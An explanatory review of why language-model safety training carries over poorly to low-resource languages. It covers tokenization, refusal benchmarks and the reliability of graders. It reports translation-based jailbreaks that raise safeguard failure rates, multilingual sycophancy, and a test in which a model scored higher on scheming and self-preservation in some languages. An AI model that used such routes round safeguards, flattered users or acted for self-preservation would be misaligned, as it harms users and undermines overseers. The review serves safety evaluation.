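# Post-hoc safety alignment and why it struggles in rare languages

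## How safety is added to a language model, and which languages are rare

Post-hoc safety alignment is the training that developers give a large language model after it has learned to produce text, so that it refuses harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones. Developers do most of this training in English and a few other widely written languages, and they rely on the behaviour carrying over to the rest. It often carries over badly to languages with little text online, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in Yoruba or Khmer. This happens partly because of what each stage of training does to a model, and partly because the model has been trained on little text in these languages before safety training starts.

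### From web text to a refusal

A language model takes some text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Developers choose the list of tokens in advance by finding which strings of characters appear often in a sample of text. Common English words usually get their own token, while a word from a language that rarely appears in the sample tends to be split into many small fragments.

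Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, produces the base model. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the text. The model learns grammar, facts, and the conventions of sermons, recipes and scams because they help it predict the next token.

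Suppose someone asks a base model for a letter that would trick a pensioner into giving up her bank details. Pre-training doesn't mark this as a request to be answered. The model continues the text in a way that resembles the web, so it may write the letter, a string of similar requests, or a stranger's reply on a forum. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried harmful prompts on the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Even in common languages, the model engaged with only about a third of them, and it complied in 77% of its on-topic answers.

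Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example prompts, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and continues next-token training on those answers. For the letter, the example answer might be a refusal to help deceive anyone, with some advice on spotting this kind of fraud. After enough examples, the opening words of a refusal become the most likely continuation of any prompt that resembles the harmful ones in the set. No developer can write an example for every harmful request, so the method works only if the model treats new harmful requests like the ones it has already seen.

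Writing ideal answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So developers also collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a person's judgement of which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these pairs to score any answer. It should score the fraudulent letter low, a refusal higher, and a refusal with a useful warning perhaps higher still.

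In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty for differing too much from the SFT version keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. After this training, the model should reliably refuse the request for the letter. Developers vary the details, and some replace part of the human judgement with a model that applies written principles, but the order of the steps is much the same.

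A refusal is ordinary text. The model produces it token by token, as it would produce the letter, because training has made those tokens likely after that prompt. (Some developers also run a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers for harm.) Shen and colleagues sort answers to harmful prompts into three categories. In a harmless answer, the model recognizes the malicious intent and declines. In a harmful one, it engages and supplies the content. An irrelevant answer is nonsense or misses the instruction. Irrelevant answers hardly matter in English but are more common in rare languages. A model that responds to the pensioner request with nonsense has done no harm, but it has not refused the request either.

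Shen and colleagues also divide the making of a model into a pre-training stage, on a vast corpus, and a post-hoc alignment stage, in which developers fine-tune the resulting model on alignment data. "Post-hoc" means after the fact, and here it means after the model has learned about the world and its languages. Pre-training uses far more data. FineWeb2, a public collection of web text for pre-training, holds over 4 billion documents even without English, according to Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, describe an alignment project for Hindi in which 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. A set of that size can redirect what a model already does in Hindi, but it would hardly teach the model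 the language.

### What counts as rare

A rare language here means one with little text in the training data, which most papers call "low-resource". The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is rare. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, puts it in the bottom tier because so much of the Philippine internet is in English.

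Developers seldom publish what data they used for pre-training, so researchers often estimate a language's share of it from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Common Crawl says its data, usually filtered by other parties, is a primary training source for many large language models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) groups languages using thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. It places ten languages above 1%: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Its middle group is Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian, and its group below 0.1% is Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same thresholds, and its lowest group includes widely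 spoken languages such as Tamil, Telugu, Marathi, Urdu and Gujarati.

Joshi and colleagues (2020) instead sorted languages into classes from 0 to 5 by how much labelled and unlabelled data each one has. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes class 5, the "Winners", as having a dominant online presence and heavy government and industrial investment, and class 4, the "Underdogs", as having plenty of raw text and a dedicated research community. Most low-resource languages fall in classes 0 to 3. The table shows both measures, with exact shares from Burkert and colleagues, ranges from Aziz and colleagues, and the classes that *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a speech dataset, lists for Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba.

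| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Joshi class |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 5 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 5 |
| Hindi | between 0.1% and 1% | 4 |
| Swahili | below 0.1% | 2 |
| Yoruba | below 0.1% | 2 |

English pages therefore outnumber those in either Swahili or Yoruba by more than 400 to one. Some languages fall below 0.1%. Nepali has 0.053% of pages, and Fijian and Dzongkha have 0.0001% each, or one page in a million.

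Arabic is a Winner on one measure but middling on the other. The third grouping comes from No Language Left Behind (NLLB), Meta's translation project. Shen and colleagues used it to choose their languages, and describe the distinction only as the general amount of linguistic resources available, with no numeric cut-off. Their low-resource group includes Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Luo, Maori, Armenian and Urdu. Labels can differ even within one paper. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* labels Bengali medium-resource by crawl share, but low-resource where it lists the languages of MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts. An average for "low-resource languages" may thus cover rather different languages from one study to the next.

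Aziz and colleagues call a language's share of Common Crawl a coarse proxy. Common Crawl counts HTML pages by the main language that an automatic detector assigns to them, so a two-sentence page counts as much as a long article, and the detector's mistakes affect the count. The archive also leans towards English, as Common Crawl acknowledges. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English at 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, and Arabic at 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers. Still, Burkert and colleagues found that the quality of models' translations rose with the logarithm of a language's share, with a correlation of 0.86 across languages.

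The share also doesn't reflect what developers do after pre-training. Burkert and colleagues keep Arabic and Korean in their top tier, although Czech and Indonesian have more pages, because the leading laboratories give Arabic and Korean dedicated training and evaluation. This extra work may matter as much for safety as the number of pages.

Nearly every language falls below the line, whatever the cut-off. The world has over 7,000 languages, and Common Crawl's detector can identify 160. Even if all 160 cleared the 0.1% line, more than 6,800 would remain, and most of the 160 don't clear it. An automated tally, Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, counts 122 language codes under the line in a 2026 crawl. That figure hasn't been independently checked, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a text collection built to cover as many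 languages as possible, gives a similar result using different criteria. It has text in 2,282 languages and places 2,003 of them in its most poorly supplied group. Azime and colleagues calculate that Africa's more than 2,000 languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, compared with 13.3% for Russian.

### What has to carry over from English

Safety training covers even fewer languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of the 24 with a system report, 20 supported many languages, and only 5 reported any multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers). Some developers may have done this work without reporting it. Safety research also concentrates on English. Yong and colleagues surveyed publications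 from one family of language-technology conferences and found that 118 safety papers from 2024 dealt with English alone and 35 with anything else.

So for most languages, refusal has to come out of training that took place in other languages. If the pensioner request arrives in Yoruba, and the model has never seen a Yoruba example of a refusal, the pipeline works only under four conditions:

1. The model represents the Yoruba prompt close to its English equivalent. Inside the model every prompt becomes a long list of numbers, and prompts with the same meaning need to have similar lists whatever the language.
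2. Harmful and harmless prompts stay separable there. In Yoruba, too, the request for a fraudulent letter has to lie measurably apart from a request for a birthday letter.
3. The refusal decision reads that separation. The difference between the two prompts must actually set off the refusal that safety training put in place, as it does in English.
4. The model can write a sensible answer in the language. A refusal that comes out as gibberish protects the pensioner, perhaps, but leaves the user with nothing.

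These conditions can fail separately. A model might separate harmful Yoruba prompts from harmless ones, but represent both so far from the English prompts that they don't trigger a refusal learned in English. Or Yoruba and English prompts might share a region, but the signal of harm in Yoruba might be too weak to trigger a refusal. The answer alone doesn't show which has happened. Aziz and colleagues make this point about the second and third conditions, since a model that doesn't detect harm and one that detects it without acting on it give the same compliant reply. A model that doesn't detect harm needs better representations of the language, which is a large job, while one that detects it without acting on it may need only a small adjustment to its existing representations. A failure of the fourth condition is easier to spot because the answer is classified as irrelevant.

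### The trouble with half-learned languages

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the gap between pre-training and safety training mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. When a prompt is covered only by pre-training, the model is able to respond but has no trained habit of declining. Languages are one good example. A web crawl picks up at least some Yoruba even if nobody planned for it, whereas a Yoruba safety example exists only if somebody decided to make one.

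The mismatch does little harm at either extreme. A model that has learned nothing of a language cannot write a usable fraudulent letter in it. If the model has learned the language about as well as English, there is a fair chance that the four conditions hold and its refusal carries over from English. The problem is harder in languages the model has only partly learned. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in Kamba, a language of Kenya, it gave on-topic answers to 65% of harmful prompts, and 28% of those answers complied. Newer models have learned more, but still unevenly. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0 over seven tasks in 14 African languages, against 81.0 in English. Burkert and colleagues find that the penalty in translation narrows with successive releases, so the set of partly learned languages keeps changing, and presumably gains languages that earlier models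 could not use.

When a model has only half learned a language, its ability to help survives better than its ability to refuse, plausibly because the two require different things. To write the pensioner letter, the model needs the gist of the request, and pre-training on billions of documents taught it to continue a text from its gist. To refuse, it needs to detect what makes the request harmful, clearly enough to trigger a behaviour it learned later, from far fewer examples, nearly all in other languages. If it processes the prompt imprecisely, it may pick up the topic but miss the harmful intent, and so help with the request.

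If that is right, a modest amount of extra Yoruba text in pre-training could make a model riskier in Yoruba before making it safer, because the model would learn to give usable answers before it learned to refuse reliably. Nobody has measured how the risk changes as more text is added. The one comparison that Shen and colleagues ran shows no sign of an initial rise in risk. After the same safety fine-tuning, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pre-training was slightly less harmful in rare languages.

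## How refusal and harm differ between languages

Researchers first measured the gap in 2023 and 2024, mostly by testing GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) raised the rate at which the model's safeguards failed from under 1% to 79% by translating harmful English prompts into rare languages. Deng and colleagues (2024), who built the MultiJail prompts, found that harmful content was about three times as likely in rare languages as in common ones, even when nobody was trying to get around the safeguards. Shen and colleagues published GPT-4's results for each language, using two rates that need to be read together.

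### What GPT-4 did in 2024

The harmful rate is the share of on-topic answers that are harmful, and the following rate is the share of all answers that are on topic. A safe and competent model would have a harmful rate near 0% and a following rate near 100%. GPT-4 came close in the nine common languages that Shen and colleagues tested, with harmful rates of 0–2% and following rates of 98–100%. In nine rare languages, its harmful rates were 25–38% and its following rates were 65–82%.

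The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it overstates how many prompts end in a harmful answer. In Igbo, for example, GPT-4 had a following rate of 72% and a harmful rate of 38%. Out of every 100 harmful prompts, 72 got an on-topic answer, and 38% of those answers, or about 27, were harmful. The other 45 on-topic answers were refusals, and the remaining 28 answers were irrelevant. The same arithmetic gives the last three columns for the other languages in the table.

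| Language | Harmful rate | Following rate | Harmful answers per 100 prompts | Refusals per 100 prompts | Irrelevant answers per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 1% | 98% | 1 | 97 | 2 |
| Armenian | 26% | 82% | 21 | 61 | 18 |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% | 27 | 52 | 21 |
| Igbo | 38% | 72% | 27 | 45 | 28 |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% | 18 | 47 | 35 |

Javanese has a lower harmful rate than Igbo but just as many harmful answers, because GPT-4 stayed on topic more often. Kamba has the fewest harmful answers of the four rare languages, but GPT-4 refused fewer than half the prompts there. It simply missed the point of a third of them. (The paper's introduction puts GPT-4 at 35% harmful and 80% following in rare languages. The rows of its own table average 30% and 74%.)

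To get these numbers, Shen and colleagues translated English prompts with one of Meta's NLLB models, translated GPT-4's answers back into English with the same model, and had GPT-4 sort the results. If a prompt lost its meaning when translated into Igbo, or the answer lost its meaning when translated back, the answer could be counted as irrelevant.

### Newer models and more languages

In October 2026, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reported a much wider test of ten widely deployed models in English and 78 rare languages. The study counts only prompts that a model answered safely in English, because otherwise a model that is already unsafe in English would look as if translation had weakened it.

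Suppose a hypothetical model gets 200 harmful prompts and answers 180 of them safely in English. In Yoruba, it gives unsafe answers to 54 of those 180 and to 16 of the other 20. Its plain unsafe rate in Yoruba is 70 out of 200, or 35%. The conditional rate counts only the prompts it answered safely in English, so it is 54 out of 180, or 30%.

For prompts that a model had handled safely in English, the mean rate of unsafe answers in rare languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across the ten models.

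The study is much less useful for deciding which model is safest. Migone applied the condition in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though the underlying answers were the same. To see how this could happen, suppose a second model answers only 120 of the 200 prompts safely in English, and answers 30 of those unsafely in Yoruba. Its conditional rate is 25%, lower than the first model's 30%. But those 120 may be the easy prompts. If the first model also answered all of them safely in English, and only 24 of them unsafely in Yoruba, its rate on the shared prompts would be 20%, lower than the second model's 25%.

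The unsafe answers also cluster in certain language families, broadly the same ones for every model. Welo Data (2026), the company that first published the research, reports the largest increases in Nilo-Saharan and in Niger-Congo, the family that includes Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili. Migone cautions that this shared ordering is confounded with broken translations. If the software translates badly into a whole family, models may look unsafe there partly because the prompts are garbled. But the differences between models in how the families rank remained after every control Migone applied, so bad translation probably isn't the only cause.

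Welo Data sells training data to AI developers, so it would gain if they decided they needed more data in rare languages. Its press release of November 2025 (Welo Data) names one of its own data scientists, David Harper, as lead author, though the company announced that Migone would present the research at a technology conference. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of the method, describes commercial machine translation, human checks on a sample of the translations, more than 210,000 outputs and an automated grader. The numbers may still be right, but they would be more convincing if someone without a commercial interest repeated the test.

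*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) covers far fewer languages and uses prompts written in those languages instead of translations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. Refusal rates were lower for languages with less presence online. However, each rate is based on only 14 prompts, so a single answer changes it by about 7 percentage points, more than the difference between Yoruba and Igbo.

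Faruna scores each language by the share of English refusals lost, defined as 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in that language and R_EN is the rate in English. For Igala, this should be 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper instead reports 0.55, which is 0.90 − 0.35. Its other three scores are also calculated by subtraction alone, and this error understates the loss.

A bigger problem is that the English prompts ask for something harmful directly, while the West African ones put the request in a cultural setting that a native speaker might use. Because language and framing change together, this design can't separate their effects to test Faruna's argument that language matters most. The classifier is also crude. It looks for English refusal phrases, so it may count a Hausa refusal as compliance, and it treats most answers under 20 words as refusals whatever they contain.

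Studies with more prompts still find a drop in safety outside English, though its size varies a lot. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used 400 prompts in each of English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers. GPT-4o Mini's share of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. GPT-4 had almost no trouble with Turkish in Shen and colleagues' test, which classed it as a common language, so a common language that one model handles safely can still cause problems for another.

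The second model in that test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, had the opposite problem. It refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it refused safe prompts two to four times as often in the other 11 languages (13.0% to 23.7%) as in English (6.4%). Counting only harmful answers would miss these unnecessary refusals.

Even for a single model, the gap depends heavily on the prompts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The model produced no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe (9.3%). That difference is clear but much smaller than the 28-point drop in Turkish.

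### Models that are least safe in English

Some models are least safe in English, even though the findings above suggest that models are less safe the rarer the language. The best evidence for this comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. They gave each configuration the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages and collected ten answers to each prompt in each language, about 1.9 million answers in all. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English.

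They analysed the answers with item response theory, which examiners developed to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. Here the student is a model, the question is a harmful prompt, and a safe answer counts as a correct one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The terms are:

- **P(safe)**: the probability that this model answers this prompt safely in this language.
- **σ**: the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%.
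- **θ**: the model's general safety.
- **δ**: how much safer or less safe this particular model is in this language than in English. A negative value means less safe.
- **β**: how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- **γ**: how much harder the language makes prompts in general, for every model.
- **τ**: any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language, beyond what the other terms predict.
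- **α**: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

In an invented example with α = 1, θ = 0.9 and β = −1.6, the bracket for English is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. Since σ(2.5) is 92%, the model fails on this prompt about 8% of the time. In Swahili, the model is a little weaker (δ = −0.3), the language is slightly harder for all models (γ = 0.2), and this prompt is especially difficult (τ = 0.8). The bracket falls to (0.9 − 0.3) − (−1.6 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 77%, so the failure rate almost triples, to 23%. Without the τ term it would be only 12%, so most of the increase comes from the difficulty specific to this prompt in Swahili, which a developer could not tell from the two failure rates alone.

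Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ would leave all the predictions unchanged, so researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the language or its prompts are responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that gave the most similar results across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that the other τ values were mostly small unless the data showed otherwise.

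The 22 configurations that were least safe in English consist of all 16 for xAI's Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek, and 2 of the 5 for Claude. The reversal is less widespread than this count suggests, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of them tested at four settings. The Grok and DeepSeek configurations amount to about five models. DeepSeek also failed on only about 3% of prompts overall, which leaves little room for a large gap between languages. GPT models often followed the older pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

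For Grok, though, the reversal is large. Its configurations failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The eight that didn't reason before answering failed on 35.4% and 18.8%. On XSafety, a different set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this group now included eight GPT configurations and had eight fewer from Grok. So the reversal also occurs outside MultiJail, although which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

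Other studies have also found models that fail most often in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, reports this for a Llama model, and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports it for AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali or Swahili because it didn't understand the question. They used a second model to sort Grok's safe answers into genuine refusals and signs of incomprehension, and found an incomprehension rate of 2.2%. Correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than 1%, and English stayed 6 to 9 points worse than every rare language in the test. They also read 300 answers from configurations that were least safe in English. The English answers complied in detail, while those in rare languages were short refusals.

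The cause of this pattern is unclear. The MultiJail prompts may work best in English because they were originally written in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the pattern also appears on XSafety, which was translated through a different process. They suggest that the companies may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety, but do not offer a mechanism.

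Their results also show that models can do well in a rare language on average and still fail unexpectedly on many prompts. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft, property crime and weapons were over-represented among the worst cases, while abstract topics such as discrimination caused less trouble. Models were also less consistent in rare languages, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and complying on the next, so a test that collects one answer per prompt will give noisy results for these languages.

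Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different facts predict whether an answer will be safe, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on language alone score 0.531, those based on both prompt and language score 0.896, and the full formula scores 0.940. The formula's score drops to 0.834 on a family of models not used to fit it, below the 0.863 scored by a simple lookup of past results for each prompt and language.

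The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. A language model graded the answers, and such graders may be less reliable outside English. The method for choosing the 40 anchor prompts is a rule of thumb. The study also includes no open models, whose internals researchers can examine.

### Confusion, bad translations and unreliable graders

Zhang and colleagues ruled out incomprehension for Grok, but it is a serious problem elsewhere. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that Aya 101, an open model built to cover 101 languages, looked safe in Yoruba mainly because it understood so little, scoring just 0.28 for comprehension. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, separates refusals from deflections, which are answers that miss the point of the prompt or go off topic. When prompts switched from English to an African language, refusals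 fell and deflections rose, but harmful answers didn't rise much.

Shen and colleagues' harmful rate avoids part of this problem by excluding irrelevant answers, which removes a third of the prompts in Kamba. The remaining answers come from prompts that the model understood, and those prompts may not be typical.

Bad translations can make a model look more or less safe than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 MultiJail prompts against the English originals. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, although MultiJail's creators say native speakers did the translations. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. A grader working from the English original might mark a helpful answer as unsafe, even though it is harmless. If the grader marks the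 answer as safe, the model gets credit for handling a harmful request that it never received.

Across the whole set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. This is reassuring for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but less so for Swahili and Javanese, where τ caused the most trouble, because the study measured their translation quality automatically, without native ratings. A GPT-5.2 grader also judged 45 of the 315 English prompts to be benign or mostly harmless, including a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that answers this request helpfully could lose marks for safety.

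Most of these studies use a language model as the grader, because few teams can pay speakers of many languages to read thousands of answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) graded each answer twice, in the original language and in translation. The two labels agreed for 83.1% of Swahili answers and 72.4% of Igbo ones. The grader labeled 46.6% of the Igbo answers harmful in the original and 57.1% in translation. Either it missed harm when reading Igbo, or the translation made some answers look worse than they were. Either way, a 10-point error is as large as some of the differences between languages that researchers are trying to measure.

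Models used as graders can also refuse to grade. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, asked several models to judge how other models handled unsafe prompts. Up to 70% of the judgements on native-language prompts failed or were blocked, even though the models were explicitly told to act as judges. Rates based on a few unchecked labels can also look more reliable than they are. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a 24% unsafe rate for Llama-3.1-8B on one group of Yoruba prompts, but notes that this comes from six machine-labelled answers that no Yoruba speaker has read.

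An accurate translation can still fit the culture poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts that had given unusual results and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as social security numbers. Others sounded less threatening in the new language than in English. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that some kinds of harm stay almost the same when translated into Indian languages, while others change.

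Translated tests may understate or overstate the danger. *TukaBench* suggests that they understate it, since prompts written around local life drew more harmful answers than translated English ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, however, adapting prompts to local settings led to less safe answers from Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, in every language shown, but safer answers from the other leading models in most of them. For now, nobody can correct a translated test by adding a fixed margin.

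### Flattery and deception

Besides complying with harmful requests, a model can fail its users by agreeing with a false or dangerous belief, which researchers call sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured this in six open models and 38 languages without asking the models to write anything, so garbled text couldn't affect the result. They gave each model a prompt with two ready-made replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or declining, and computed the probability the model assigned to each reply, averaged over its tokens. The model counted as sycophantic on that prompt if the agreeing reply was more probable.

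Sycophancy was higher in the rarest group of languages, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in common ones. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialized for Indian languages. In the study's middle group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic than in common languages. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, with sycophancy rising only in the rarest group. Shah and colleagues take this to mean that training data in a language protects its speakers, and that model size matters less.

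The gap between common languages and the rarest group was no smaller on dangerous topics than on neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on subjects such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral subjects.

Some of the rise could be confusion, since a model that understood nothing might pick between the two replies at random, giving a rate of about 50%. Random choice can't easily explain the whole rise, because several models went above 70% on dangerous topics in the rarest languages. But the two replies are fixed text, and a model that barely knows Khmer may assign one a higher probability because of its wording or the way it splits into tokens.

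In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model draws the model under test into staged situations and another scores the conversation from 1 to 10. Qwen's average score across five kinds of behaviour was 2.06 in Chinese and 2.08 in English, compared with 2.63 in Spanish, 2.64 in Arabic, 2.65 in Portuguese and 3.16 in Vietnamese. On average, the last four were 34.2% higher.

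Much of that difference comes from one behaviour, self-preservation, which scored the minimum of 1 in Chinese, English and Arabic but 4.4 in Vietnamese. Without it, the gap shrinks to about 18%. None of the six languages falls below the 0.1% threshold for a rare language, and Truong and colleagues had to estimate how much of each the model saw in pre-training. Gemini 2.5 Pro both translated the instructions and scored the conversations. The result is a reason to run the test in Yoruba or Khmer, where the outcome is still unknown.

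### The languages that tests reach

MultiJail and XSafety each cover ten languages. LinguaSafe, a newer set, covers 12, and M-ALERT covers five, all European languages with plenty of text. Swahili and Javanese are among the rarest languages in MultiJail, yet both have tens of millions of speakers. Even the 78 rare languages in Migone's study are only about 1% of the languages below the 0.1% line, and the study relied on machine translation for them, which tends to be worst for the languages with the least text.

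Governments have started joint testing on a similar scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, cites a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, led by Singapore. The exercise used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages across five categories of harm.

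Speakers of these languages are also writing more safety tests. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, the telecoms association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi collected more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, and in July 2026 published the 4,216 that passed validation. A third are in Swahili, and the rest are in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. The release does not include results for any model.

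Many of the existing per-language figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *TukaBench* finds that newer models do clearly better than older ones in the same family, so these rates may well be too high for their successors.

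## What pre-training builds for common and rare languages

Whether a refusal learned in English carries over to Yoruba depends heavily on how the model learned to represent Yoruba during pre-training, before safety training starts. The model learns from a small, imperfect collection of Yoruba pages, processes the text in small fragments, and uses the same parameters to learn dozens or hundreds of other languages. It still tends to develop some shared representation of meaning for English and Yoruba, though this representation is often less accurate for Yoruba.

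### How the tokenizer splits a rare language

Most popular tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding or a variant of it. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) demonstrates the procedure on the string "she_shakes_shoes", with underscores for spaces. It starts with single characters and merges the most frequent pair, "s" and "h", which occurs three times, into a new token, "sh". The next two merges produce "_sh" and "es". On a real collection of text, the procedure makes tens or hundreds of thousands of merges. English usually makes up most of the collection, so most merges produce English words and parts of words.

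Churchill and Skiena measured the effect using 997 English sentences with human translations. They divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the English original and averaged the results. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) made a similar comparison using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The table estimates how many tokens the request "Write a letter that tricks a pensioner into giving up her bank details" would take in each language, assuming it takes 15 in English. The estimates use published ratios for GPT-4o's tokenizer, from Câmara for Yoruba and Quechua and from Churchill and Skiena for the other languages.

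| Language | Tokens relative to English | Estimated tokens for the request |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 15 |
| Quechua | 1.59 | 24 |
| Hindi | 1.59 | 24 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | 26 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 47 |
| Amharic | 5.91 | 89 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 8.10 | 122 |

These are averages, and they vary with the text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports 2.37 for Yoruba, measured on programming lessons. For Vietnamese, Câmara reports 3.6, while Churchill and Skiena report 1.5 with the same tokenizer. Yoruba and Vietnamese both use many accents. A computer can store an accented letter either as one character or as a letter followed by a separate mark, which may explain some of the disagreement.

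A language's script strongly affects how many tokens its text needs. Churchill and Skiena found that small languages in the Latin alphabet often need relatively few, while those in other scripts need far more. Yoruba is an exception, with the highest GPT-4o ratio in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* despite its Latin letters. Giving languages a fairer share of the tokenizer's training text would not remove every difference, because *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) finds unequal token counts even among tokenizers each built for a single language.

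A low ratio can also be misleading. Google's older T5 model appears to encode Chinese in about a quarter of the tokens that English needs, probably because it replaces long stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token. Churchill and Skiena suggest instead that its vocabulary took in many Chinese characters, but they count only ten three-byte characters in it, and nearly all Chinese characters take three bytes in the standard encoding. Câmara found the same unknown-token problem in a Brazilian tokenizer and left out the affected results.

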